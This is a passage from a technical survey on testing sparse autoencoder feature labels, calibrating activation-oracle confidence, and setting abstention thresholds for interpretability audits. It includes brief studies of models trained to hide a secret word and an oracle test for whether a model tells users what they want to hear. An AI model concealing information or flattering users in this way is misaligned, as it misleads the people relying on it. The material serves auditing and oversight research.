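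Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this recall bias with close negatives, which are sentences chosen for their similarity and can show that a label is wrong. They conclude that existing labels tend to be too broad. They also propose an explainer that revises its labels over several rounds, which is the sensible response to a failed label. A pipeline can show the explainer the texts the scorer got wrong and ask for a narrower label. It should then test the new label on fresh texts, because the explainer has already seen the old ones.

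*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an informal check of some feature labels. Language models turned the labels into regular expressions, patterns that a computer can match exactly. About half of the labels matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

A corpus may not contain the close negatives needed to show that a label is wrong. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of its label, which will still get a perfect score. To find the mistake, someone has to write a counterexample such as "Goodbye Tom".

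Some labels wrongly name something that usually occurs alongside what the component detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* finds that features that seem to detect reasoning can instead track simpler cues that accompany it. Testing the label "reasoning" therefore requires texts with the cues but no reasoning, and texts with reasoning but none of the cues.

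A label can also describe the inputs well and still be wrong about what the component does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), which found high error rates among GPT-4's most confident labels, also tested whether labels predicted the effect of intervening on a neuron. McCann (2026) summarises the result in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, writing that labels with high scores do not necessarily predict such effects. None of the tests on input texts can show whether a label does, so a label about the model's behaviour also needs the amplification test from step 4 of the sorting procedure.

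### New texts, wordings and languages

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature will activate on new harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for 10 new texts of the same kind, and measured what share of the new texts activated the feature. They call this share the feature's sensitivity.

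In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Chance could therefore explain some of the 82 low scores, but almost certainly not the 23 lowest.

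Tian and colleagues tested whether the generated texts had failed to activate a feature because they weren't similar enough to the originals. They showed people the feature's activating texts together with one more text, without revealing where it came from. People judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

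These figures cover the easier features, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped activating when their texts were shortened. This removed 79% of the features sampled from this SAE. Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, so this test matters more for large SAEs.

Tian and colleagues deliberately left labels out of their method. Adding automated labels to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A pipeline can test a label by generating one set of texts from the feature's examples and another from the label alone. If only the first set activates the feature, the problem is the label. If neither does, the feature probably responds to only part of the pattern its examples suggest, and a better label may not exist.

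New wordings and languages are a harder test. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script to the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and looked up Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma-3-27B. The study kept features that had a label about content and that activated on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. The miss rate is how often such a feature failed to activate on another version of the same sentence:

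| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

For example, a layer-40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" activated on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The order of the columns roughly follows how much text of each kind is on the web, so training data is a plausible cause.

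The miss rates need some caution. Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that activated on the skier's name and then stopped would count as a miss. Karne also selected features that already worked in English and Russian, which favours those two languages. Neither problem explains the difference between the two Serbian scripts as easily, which grows from almost nothing at layer 16 to nine percentage points at layer 53.

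Few of these misses justify an abstention. "Olympic athletes" is still a useful label, but it should come with a list of the languages in which it has been checked. That list could matter a lot in a safety audit. If a feature labelled "deception" works mainly in English, its failure to activate on a Serbian text is only weak evidence that the text is free of deception.

### Labels that fit many features

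A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. McCann analysed 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. On average, someone who knew only the label would still have to choose between about seven features.

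The researchers had often noticed differences that the short labels left out. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages". A pipeline that keeps only a short phrase loses such details.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure the problem. For a feature f, one first finds k other features that activate on many of the same texts. For each such neighbour g, one collects texts t⁺ that activate f but not g, and texts t⁻ that activate g but not f. A judge J reads f's label and estimates how likely f is to activate on each text. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, averaged over the neighbours:

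S = (1/k) Σ P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

If f activates on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology, the label "plural nouns" fits both kinds of text equally well, so it should score about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. A pipeline should count ties as half, because under the formula as written, a judge that gave both texts the same probability every time would score 0 instead of 0.5.

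McCann estimates that testing a label against eight neighbours, with four pairs for each, takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann's alternative, which needs no new model calls, divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label. This is too crude for deciding when to abstain, because a perfectly accurate "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009, far below a useless label that happened to be unique.

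McCann also did not run the discrimination score on any features or measure machine-written labels, which McCann expects to be worse. The 722 features come from many layers of two models, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers, so an auditor who works with one layer would probably see fewer shared labels. If a label fails only this test, the pipeline should keep it, try to make it more specific, and record how many other features share it.

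### Tests that need another training run

The remaining tests examine the SAE and the scoring method as a whole. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether labels would score well on a model that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

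- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation

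The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and used 32 features per token. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference.

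Many of the labels on the randomised models were probably correct. A random network turns the same token into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "Tom", and "the word Tom" is then a true label. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but in the randomised models it was lower and did not rise.

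The study therefore gives no error rate for individual labels. It shows that a high score is not evidence that the model has learned the concept, even when the label does predict the activations. A pipeline can check a single feature with little compute and no random model by comparing its label with a simpler one. If "activates on the token Tom" predicts the activations as well as "references to male friends", the pipeline should keep the simpler label.

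In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a direction within that limit can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction of any concept the model uses, which is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions.

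The stricter baseline fixed the encoder, which largely determines when each feature activates, at random values. About 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 on 100 texts. Guessing would score that high for only about one feature in 60,000, so luck doesn't explain the result. Random directions in a trained model's activations evidently pick up some describable patterns. The random encoder's scores are therefore a much better baseline for an SAE than 0.5, the score expected from guessing. If a new SAE scores only slightly higher than the random encoder, that is weak evidence that it learned anything special.

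Another useful check is to train the same SAE again from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE. They counted a feature as present in another run if the decoder direction of some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

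The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable from its label alone, with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their rarity. As a group, the unstable features from one run span similar directions to those from another, so each SAE seems to divide a shared region in its own way.

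However, the features that matter most can be less reproducible than random ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause is the same kind of huge activation that creates dead features. It makes one direction account for nearly all of the variance, and every run builds that direction from a different set of features.

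The two studies are compatible because the features that make up this direction are only about 1% of the SAE, so Gerasimov and colleagues would rarely have drawn them in random samples. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and reproducibility across all features. But an auditor with limited time will usually start with the top 50. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

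The amount of training data also affects how many features reappear in another run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Label scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. So a good label score can't replace checking whether a feature reappears in a second training run.

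If a feature fails to reappear, its label may still describe it correctly. The pipeline can keep the label but should mark it as specific to one SAE, and nobody should cite it as evidence that the model has a separate representation of the concept.

### From failed tests to abstentions

When every label fails, the pipeline still has to determine whether the explainer missed a pattern or the feature has none, a case Kim and colleagues call a noisy activation. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) offers a test that needs no label. A person or a language model sees four texts that activate the feature and one that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features and averaged 64% correct, scoring below 30% on only one feature in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's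 scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a model can run most of these tests.

The tests then fit together as follows:

1. Score the label on 50 activating texts and 50 random non-activating ones. It needs at least 70 right answers and a higher score than almost all shuffled labels. If it fails, ask for one new label based on different examples, then go to step 4 if that fails too.
2. Replace the random texts with 50 close negatives. If the label drops below 70, ask for a narrower one and repeat steps 1 and 2 on fresh texts. After two failed revisions, go to step 4.
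3. Generate 10 texts from the label and 10 from the activating examples. If most of both sets activate the feature, accept the label. If only the second set does, treat this as a failure of step 2. If neither does, keep the label only with a note that the feature responds to part of the pattern.
4. Withhold the label and try the remaining explanations from the sorting procedure: an output effect, several patterns, or a measurable quantity. If none of them works, run the intruder test with 50 questions. At 40% or more, which guessing reaches about once in 1,000 features, return NOT-IN-WORDS and record the score. Below that, return NO-PATTERN.
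5. For accepted labels that an audit will rely on, test translations, neighbouring features and a second SAE. Failures here restrict what the label can support, but they do not remove it.

The cut-offs in steps 1 and 4 protect against labels that pass by luck, and only a comparison with expert verdicts can show whether they are strict enough. Agreement between several explainers would increase confidence in a label, but it can't replace step 2, because explainers given the same examples can all produce the same broad label.

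In a hypothetical run of the sequence on the disease feature, the label "medical text" scores 98 out of 100 in step 1 and 50 in step 2. The explainer is then given the medical texts that the scorer got wrong and proposes "names of infectious diseases", which scores 96 and then 91 on fresh texts. The feature activates on nine of the 10 texts generated from the new label and on all 10 generated from the examples, so the pipeline accepts the label. Another feature gets the label "various nouns", which scores 56, and a second attempt scores 53. It has no coherent output effect, its clusters fail, and its activation follows nothing measurable. The judge finds the intruder in 11 of 50 questions, or 22%, and the pipeline returns NO-PATTERN.

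## Measuring how confident an explainer should be

Running all of these tests on every label would take a lot of resources, so a pipeline needs an early estimate of which labels to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to get this estimate on four activation oracles. The most obvious one, asking the explainer how sure it is, performed worst on all four.

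### Five ways to attach a confidence

Suppose an oracle reads an activation and answers "moon". Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. The first method, answer probability, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

c = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the token probabilities takes only one generation, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets a confidence of 0.90 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. The product also covers only one wording, even if the model was equally likely to write a synonym.

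The second method, agreement, puts the same question to the oracle k times with some randomness and reports the share of the most common answer:

c = (samples that give the most common answer) / k

Measuring agreement doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it does require k generations (Torrielli and colleagues used 20). If the labels are phrases, the pipeline also has to group those that mean the same thing.

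In the third method, the oracle answers and then gets a second question, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" The confidence is the number it writes, divided by 100.

The fourth method prompts the oracle for one of five fixed replies, from "very low" to "very high". Instead of having the oracle generate a reply, the method computes the probability of each one and rescales the five probabilities to sum to 1. The confidence is then either the probability of "very high" or the average of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, weighted by the probabilities of the corresponding replies.

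Forced choice, the last method, needs a list of candidate answers. For each candidate j, it adds up the log probabilities of the candidate's tokens to get a score sⱼ. The answer is the candidate with the highest score, and its confidence is its share of the total:

c = exp(s_best) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

None of the five requires examples with known answers, although such examples help to tune some of them.

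### The secret word task

Torrielli and colleagues used the secret word task on which Karvonen and colleagues had tested their oracle, because its right answers are known exactly. They had 20 copies of the target model, each hiding a different word. They gave each copy prompts such as "Hint me", took its activations at the last ten tokens, and asked the oracle for the secret word. The 20 words, 100 prompts and three versions of the question gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The secret word never appeared in the nearby text, so the oracle could not copy it from there. Without activations, the oracle could be right at most one time in 20.

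Each cell gives the accuracy, the ECE and the AUROC, in that order. Agreement is at a sampling temperature of 1.0, and the row for fixed replies uses the probability of "very high":

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 41%, 0.26, 0.84 | 23%, 0.13, 0.84 | 22%, 0.04, 0.67 | 43%, 0.15, 0.91 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 40%, 0.06, 0.83 | 23%, 0.15, 0.85 | 22%, 0.18, 0.72 | 43%, 0.13, 0.89 |
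| Written number | 41%, 0.58, 0.52 | 23%, 0.75, 0.40 | 22%, 0.78, 0.50 | 43%, 0.56, 0.53 |
| Fixed replies | 41%, 0.43, 0.81 | 23%, 0.07, 0.78 | 22%, 0.18, 0.64 | 43%, 0.09, 0.81 |
| Forced choice | 65%, 0.08, 0.94 | 53%, 0.08, 0.94 | 59%, 0.09, 0.92 | 55%, 0.13, 0.96 |

The written confidence score is close to useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on practically every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. Nobody had trained these oracles to state their confidence, so training might still help.

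The fixed replies measure the same thing and work much better. "Very high" was the most likely reply on nearly every sample, so picking the most likely reply would have been as uninformative as before. The useful information was in the probabilities of the other replies. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 because it nearly always answered "No", but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

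A low ECE can be misleading on its own. An oracle that is right 22% of the time could report 22% confidence on every answer and get an ECE of zero, without helping anyone find the right answers. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction on a random half of the Qwen3-8B samples, and the ECE of the written number fell from 0.58 to 0.01 on the other half. This kind of correction can't turn a poor ranking into a good one, so the number was still useless for picking out the right answers, even though it was well calibrated.

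They also tried a harder split, fitting the correction on ten of the words and testing it on the other ten. The written number's ECE stayed above 0.2, and agreement's ECE rose slightly, from 0.06 to about 0.09. Words differ a lot in difficulty. Using agreement, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. Features probably differ at least as much, so calibration on features about grammar can't be assumed to hold for features about deception.

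### Why forced choice wins

At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those samples, forced choice found the right word between 32% and 48% of the time. It was right in about one case in four even when none of the 20 sampled answers had named the word.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, and a generic word like "secret" can take up most of the probability even when the activation points to "moon". Forced choice leaves out the generic words, so "moon" competes with only 19 other candidates. It also improves the confidence estimates. On every oracle, the most confident half of the forced-choice answers was right at least 90% of the time.

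The comparison is a little unfair, because only forced choice uses the list. An auditor with a list could also let the oracle answer freely and discard any answer that isn't on it. On Qwen3-8B, the published figures imply that this would keep about 43% of the answers, and that about 97% of those would be right. Forced choice finds more of the words, but filtering free answers is simpler and has a built-in way to abstain.

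### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how random the samples are. At temperature T, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "moon" has a probability of 60% and "star" has 40% at T = 1, "moon" gets 69% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2. A low temperature therefore makes the samples agree more often, whether or not the answer is right.

The best temperature T depends on the oracle. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE of agreement was 0.33 at T = 0.3, 0.06 at T = 1.0 and 0.08 at T = 1.5. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE kept falling until T = 1.75, where it reached 0.04. Torrielli and colleagues propose choosing the temperature at which the average agreement on a few known words equals the accuracy on those words. Five known words were enough to get close to the best temperature.

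Tuning for calibration can make the ranking worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the ECE from 0.33 to 0.08 but lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77. The lower temperature is better for someone who only wants to know which labels to read first.

### Which method for which auditor

An auditor checking a model for a known list of problems can use forced choice. One who needs free-text answers and knows the meanings of only a few components should use agreement among 20 generated answers and tune the temperature on those components. With more known components, a rescaled answer probability does about as well and takes only one generation.

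The hardest case is an auditor looking for something unexpected, without a list or known examples. Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement at T = 1.0, which had the lowest worst-case ECE of the untuned free-text methods. They point out that ranking matters more than calibration here, because the auditor will start with the most confident answers and check them by hand. Answer probability ranks answers about as well as agreement does on three of the four oracles, and it takes much less compute.

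All four oracles follow the same training recipe and answer with single words. The methods might rank differently for an explainer that reads 40 snippets and writes a phrase, so anyone building such a pipeline should repeat the comparison on its own labels.

### When there is nothing to name

Every sample in the secret word task has a right answer, so any abstention would be a false abstention. The task measures whether an oracle's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't test whether that confidence drops when an activation has no describable meaning.

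Forced choice is the worst of the methods in this respect. Without a "none of these" option, it has to name a candidate, and its confidence can be high even when none of them fits. If one candidate has a log probability of −1 and the other 19 have −6, the first gets a confidence of 0.89, and the 20 candidates together hold 41% of the oracle's total probability. Subtracting 9 from every log probability leaves the confidence at 0.89, but the candidates then hold only 0.005% of the total, so the oracle would almost certainly have written something else.

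A pipeline should therefore include "none of these" as a candidate and record the total probability. A low total isn't proof that nothing is there, since forced choice often found the secret word when the oracle would have written "secret". Testing each signal on activations with nothing to find would show how informative it is. In the secret word task, these activations could come from running the same prompts through the target model from before it learned a word. If the confidence stays high, it reflects the oracle's tendencies rather than the activation.

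In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that an explanation had failed altogether. They asked a small model, Gemma 2B, for the meaning of the word "X", and replaced the model's internal state at "X" with an SAE feature's direction multiplied by a scale. If the scale was too low, the model gave contradictory explanations. If it was too high, the model gave fluent answers that would fit almost any feature, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something ...".

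They tried two signals. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and shows whether the feature has survived that far. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer, and it tends to rise when the explanations become generic. They combined the two to choose a scale:

composite = α · self-similarity − (1 − α) · entropy

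The highest self-similarity across all scales served as the signal for detecting failures. A low peak often meant that the feature was hard to explain, but the signal erred in both directions. One feature with a low peak responded to phrases of the form "from the first to the second", and the model's explanation partly captured that. Another feature, for "Sara" and "trace", had a high peak but a wrong explanation. An explainer that abstained whenever the peak was low would have wrongly abstained on the first feature and mislabeled the second.

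Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a peak above roughly 0.01 usually means success, though the cut-off differs between layers. Two random directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions often have a cosine similarity above 0.01, so anyone using the rule should first test it on random directions.

Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it made failures easier to see. Most failures then came out as a blank or as the word "repeat". A pipeline can recognise those automatically, but it can't recognise a failure that looks like a plausible definition.

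### Returning a set of labels

A pipeline can also return several labels and claim only that the right one is probably among them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such sets for neurons in image models. They start from any method that compares a neuron's activations on a collection of images with a fixed list of concepts, and picks the best match. Their procedure then has three steps:

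1. Draw K new collections from the original one with replacement, each of the same size, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on each collection and count how often it picks each concept.
3. Starting with the most common concept, add concepts to the set until they account for at least t of the K runs.

The experiments used K = 100 and t = 95. If 70 runs chose "dog", 20 chose "fur", 6 chose "cat" and 4 chose something else, the set would be "dog", "fur" and "cat".

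The coverage theorem makes two assumptions about the right concept, c\*. It has to be on the list, and its true similarity to the neuron has to exceed that of every other concept by at least some margin Δ. Let p be an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks a wrong concept, and k(S) the number of runs that picked something in the set S. If c\* were missing from S, all k(S) of those runs would have been wrong. For independent runs, this gives

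P(c\* ∈ S) ≥ Σ C(K,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k(S) − 1

which is the chance of fewer than k(S) wrong runs. The published theorem ends the sum at K − k(S) − 1, which would make the guarantee weaker as the set grows. That appears to be a slip, because the argument in the proof leads to k(S) − 1.

The margin matters a great deal. If similarity means the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then for n images and |C| concepts

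p = 2|C| · exp(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, a margin of 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.7%. A margin of 0.03 gives p above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Labels such as "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra" could easily be that close.

A more basic problem is that the runs are not independent, because all 100 collections come from the same images. If those images happen to be unrepresentative, every run has the same problem. Increasing K makes the counts more precise but adds no new information about the neuron. The sets are therefore better read as a measure of stability than as a guarantee.

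The first assumption matters most for abstaining. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but really responds to a hospital's markings. If the list doesn't include hospital markings, all 100 runs might return "lung opacity". The set would then contain only that concept, which would be wrong despite being the same in every run. The procedure also never returns an empty set, so a small set isn't evidence that a component has a meaning.

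A large set isn't proof of the opposite, because its size depends heavily on the labelling method. Yan and colleagues compared NetDissect, which uses images with human-marked concepts, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images to text. The table gives the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs:

| Image model | NetDissect | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
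| ViT-B/16 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7.0 | 5.6 |

By NetDissect, the neurons of ViT-B/16 look like the most stable of the three, and by CLIP-Dissect they look like the least.

When a component gets a large set, the first step is to merge synonyms. If the set shrinks with more data, the sample was too small. If it settles on a few distinct concepts that each appear often, the component probably belongs under SEVERAL. A set that keeps changing suggests NO-PATTERN, but the label tests and the intruder test still have to confirm it.

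For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the running time, because the activations are computed only once. A language-model explainer has to write a new label on each run. At the labelling price Paulo and colleagues report, 100 runs would cost $20,000 per million features.

### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement and concept sets both depend on wrong answers varying more across samples than right ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions on which a language model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 random samples. A standard measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

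That gap arises partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors without any disagreement. Two other findings are more informative. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied but about as many of the consistent ones, so a better explainer won't necessarily solve the problem. Answer probability was also worse at detecting the consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, so switching from agreement to probability doesn't solve it either.

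Explainers that reason before answering may make agreement harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n wrong answers include nₐ copies of answer a, the chance that two of them match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning on the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of maths problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the overall harm to majority voting was small. But in one of Althoubi's models, a higher answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Anyone who changes an explainer's reasoning setting should therefore test its confidence measure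 again.

These studies used questions with right answers, but an explainer can also consistently give a vague label, which is rarely entirely false. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that 49% of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. When they asked the oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They did not test this bias rigorously, but an oracle with such a bias could give perfectly consistent answers without using any information from the activation.

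Even if every explainer agrees on a correct label, that label may not be enough to identify the feature, as with the "plural nouns" features that McCann counted. Kim and colleagues use agreement among three explainers, but warn that such agreement may reflect shared biases.

Asking a different model helps catch errors that one model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the questions Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Explainers probably share errors more often than that, because they may share their snippets as well as some of their training data, so changing the snippets between samples is worthwhile too. The approach of Yan and colleagues shows how much the label depends on the data, which repeated sampling on fixed snippets can't show because only the explainer's output varies.

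### An example with five labels

Take two invented features. The explainer labels each one five times, from a different set of snippets each time:

| Sample | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | legal citations | various nouns |
| 2 | references to court cases | common nouns |
| 3 | legal citations | nouns in different contexts |
| 4 | citations of court rulings | general nouns |
| 5 | numbers in legal documents | various nouns |

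Both features have an agreement of 2/5 = 0.4 when labels must match word for word. When labels with the same meaning are grouped, agreement rises to 4/5 = 0.8 for A, because only the fifth label differs in meaning, and to 5/5 = 1.0 for B. A pipeline that relied on agreement would assign B higher confidence.

To check how often this much agreement arises by chance, the pipeline runs the explainer five times on each of 100 controls made of random sentences. All five labels are about nouns for 30 of the controls, but no control has four or more labels that mention court cases. Agreement of 0.8 on "legal citations" is therefore stronger evidence of a real pattern than perfect agreement on "nouns". A detection test on 100 unseen texts supports this, with 91 right answers for A's label and 54 for B's.

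Five samples are enough for an illustration but too few for a reliable confidence estimate. On Qwen3-8B, Torrielli and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13 with five samples, 0.07 with ten and 0.06 with 20, so ten is a sensible minimum.

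## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Someone has to choose the confidence threshold below which an explainer abstains. For the ten invented components, a threshold of 0.75 let through one wrong label in five. A threshold of 0.90 let through no wrong labels but also rejected the correct labels for D and E. The better threshold depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with a missing one.

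### Deriving the threshold from costs

Say that a right label is worth g, a wrong label costs c and an abstention costs a. If a label has a probability p of being right, giving it is worth pg − (1 − p)c on average, while abstaining is worth −a. The pipeline should therefore give the label if

pg − (1 − p)c > −a

Collecting the terms with p gives p(g + c) > c − a, so the threshold is

p > (c − a)/(g + c)

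With g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if there is no penalty for abstaining. It falls to 0.8 if each abstention carries a penalty of 1, perhaps because a person then has to examine the component. If the penalty for abstaining is as large as the penalty for a wrong label, the threshold is zero and the pipeline should label everything.

The formula uses a single penalty, a, for all abstentions, but a false abstention is usually worse than a correct one. If a false abstention has a penalty of 1 and a correct one has none, a equals the probability that the component has a describable meaning. For a component where that probability is 0.9, the threshold is (9 − 0.9)/10 = 0.81.

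This is a version of Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which is to abstain whenever the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. No other rule does better if the probabilities are correct. Chow also showed that the error rate can then be calculated from the abstention rates alone, without an answer key. If an explainer's confidences were perfectly calibrated, its selective risk would be the average of 1 − confidence over the accepted labels. For components A to E, that average is 12.8%, but the true selective risk is 20%. Five labels are too few to prove much, but some of the confidences that Torrielli and colleagues tested were wrong by far more, so a pipeline also needs hand checks.

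### Risk and coverage

The harm from errors and unnecessary abstentions is often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is unclear how much harm an unnecessary handover does. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to set a limit on selective risk and then maximize coverage.

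Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that this leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's. So does the reverse problem, in which one fixes the coverage and minimises the risk. In all three cases, the best strategy is to rank the answers by their individual risk and cut the list at some point. (Ties at the cut-off sometimes need a random choice.)

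In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied which combinations of risk and coverage a classifier can achieve. These range from answering every input and accepting the resulting errors to guaranteeing no errors. They proved that even for linear classifiers, and even when a perfect classifier exists, some data would force a learner with this guarantee to reject every input. Labelling components is messier than this setting, so an auditor who tolerates no wrong labels should expect very few labels.

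The curve for the ten components is uneven:

| Labels kept | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 0% |
| A to C | 30% | 33% |
| A to E | 50% | 20% |
| A to H | 80% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 40% |

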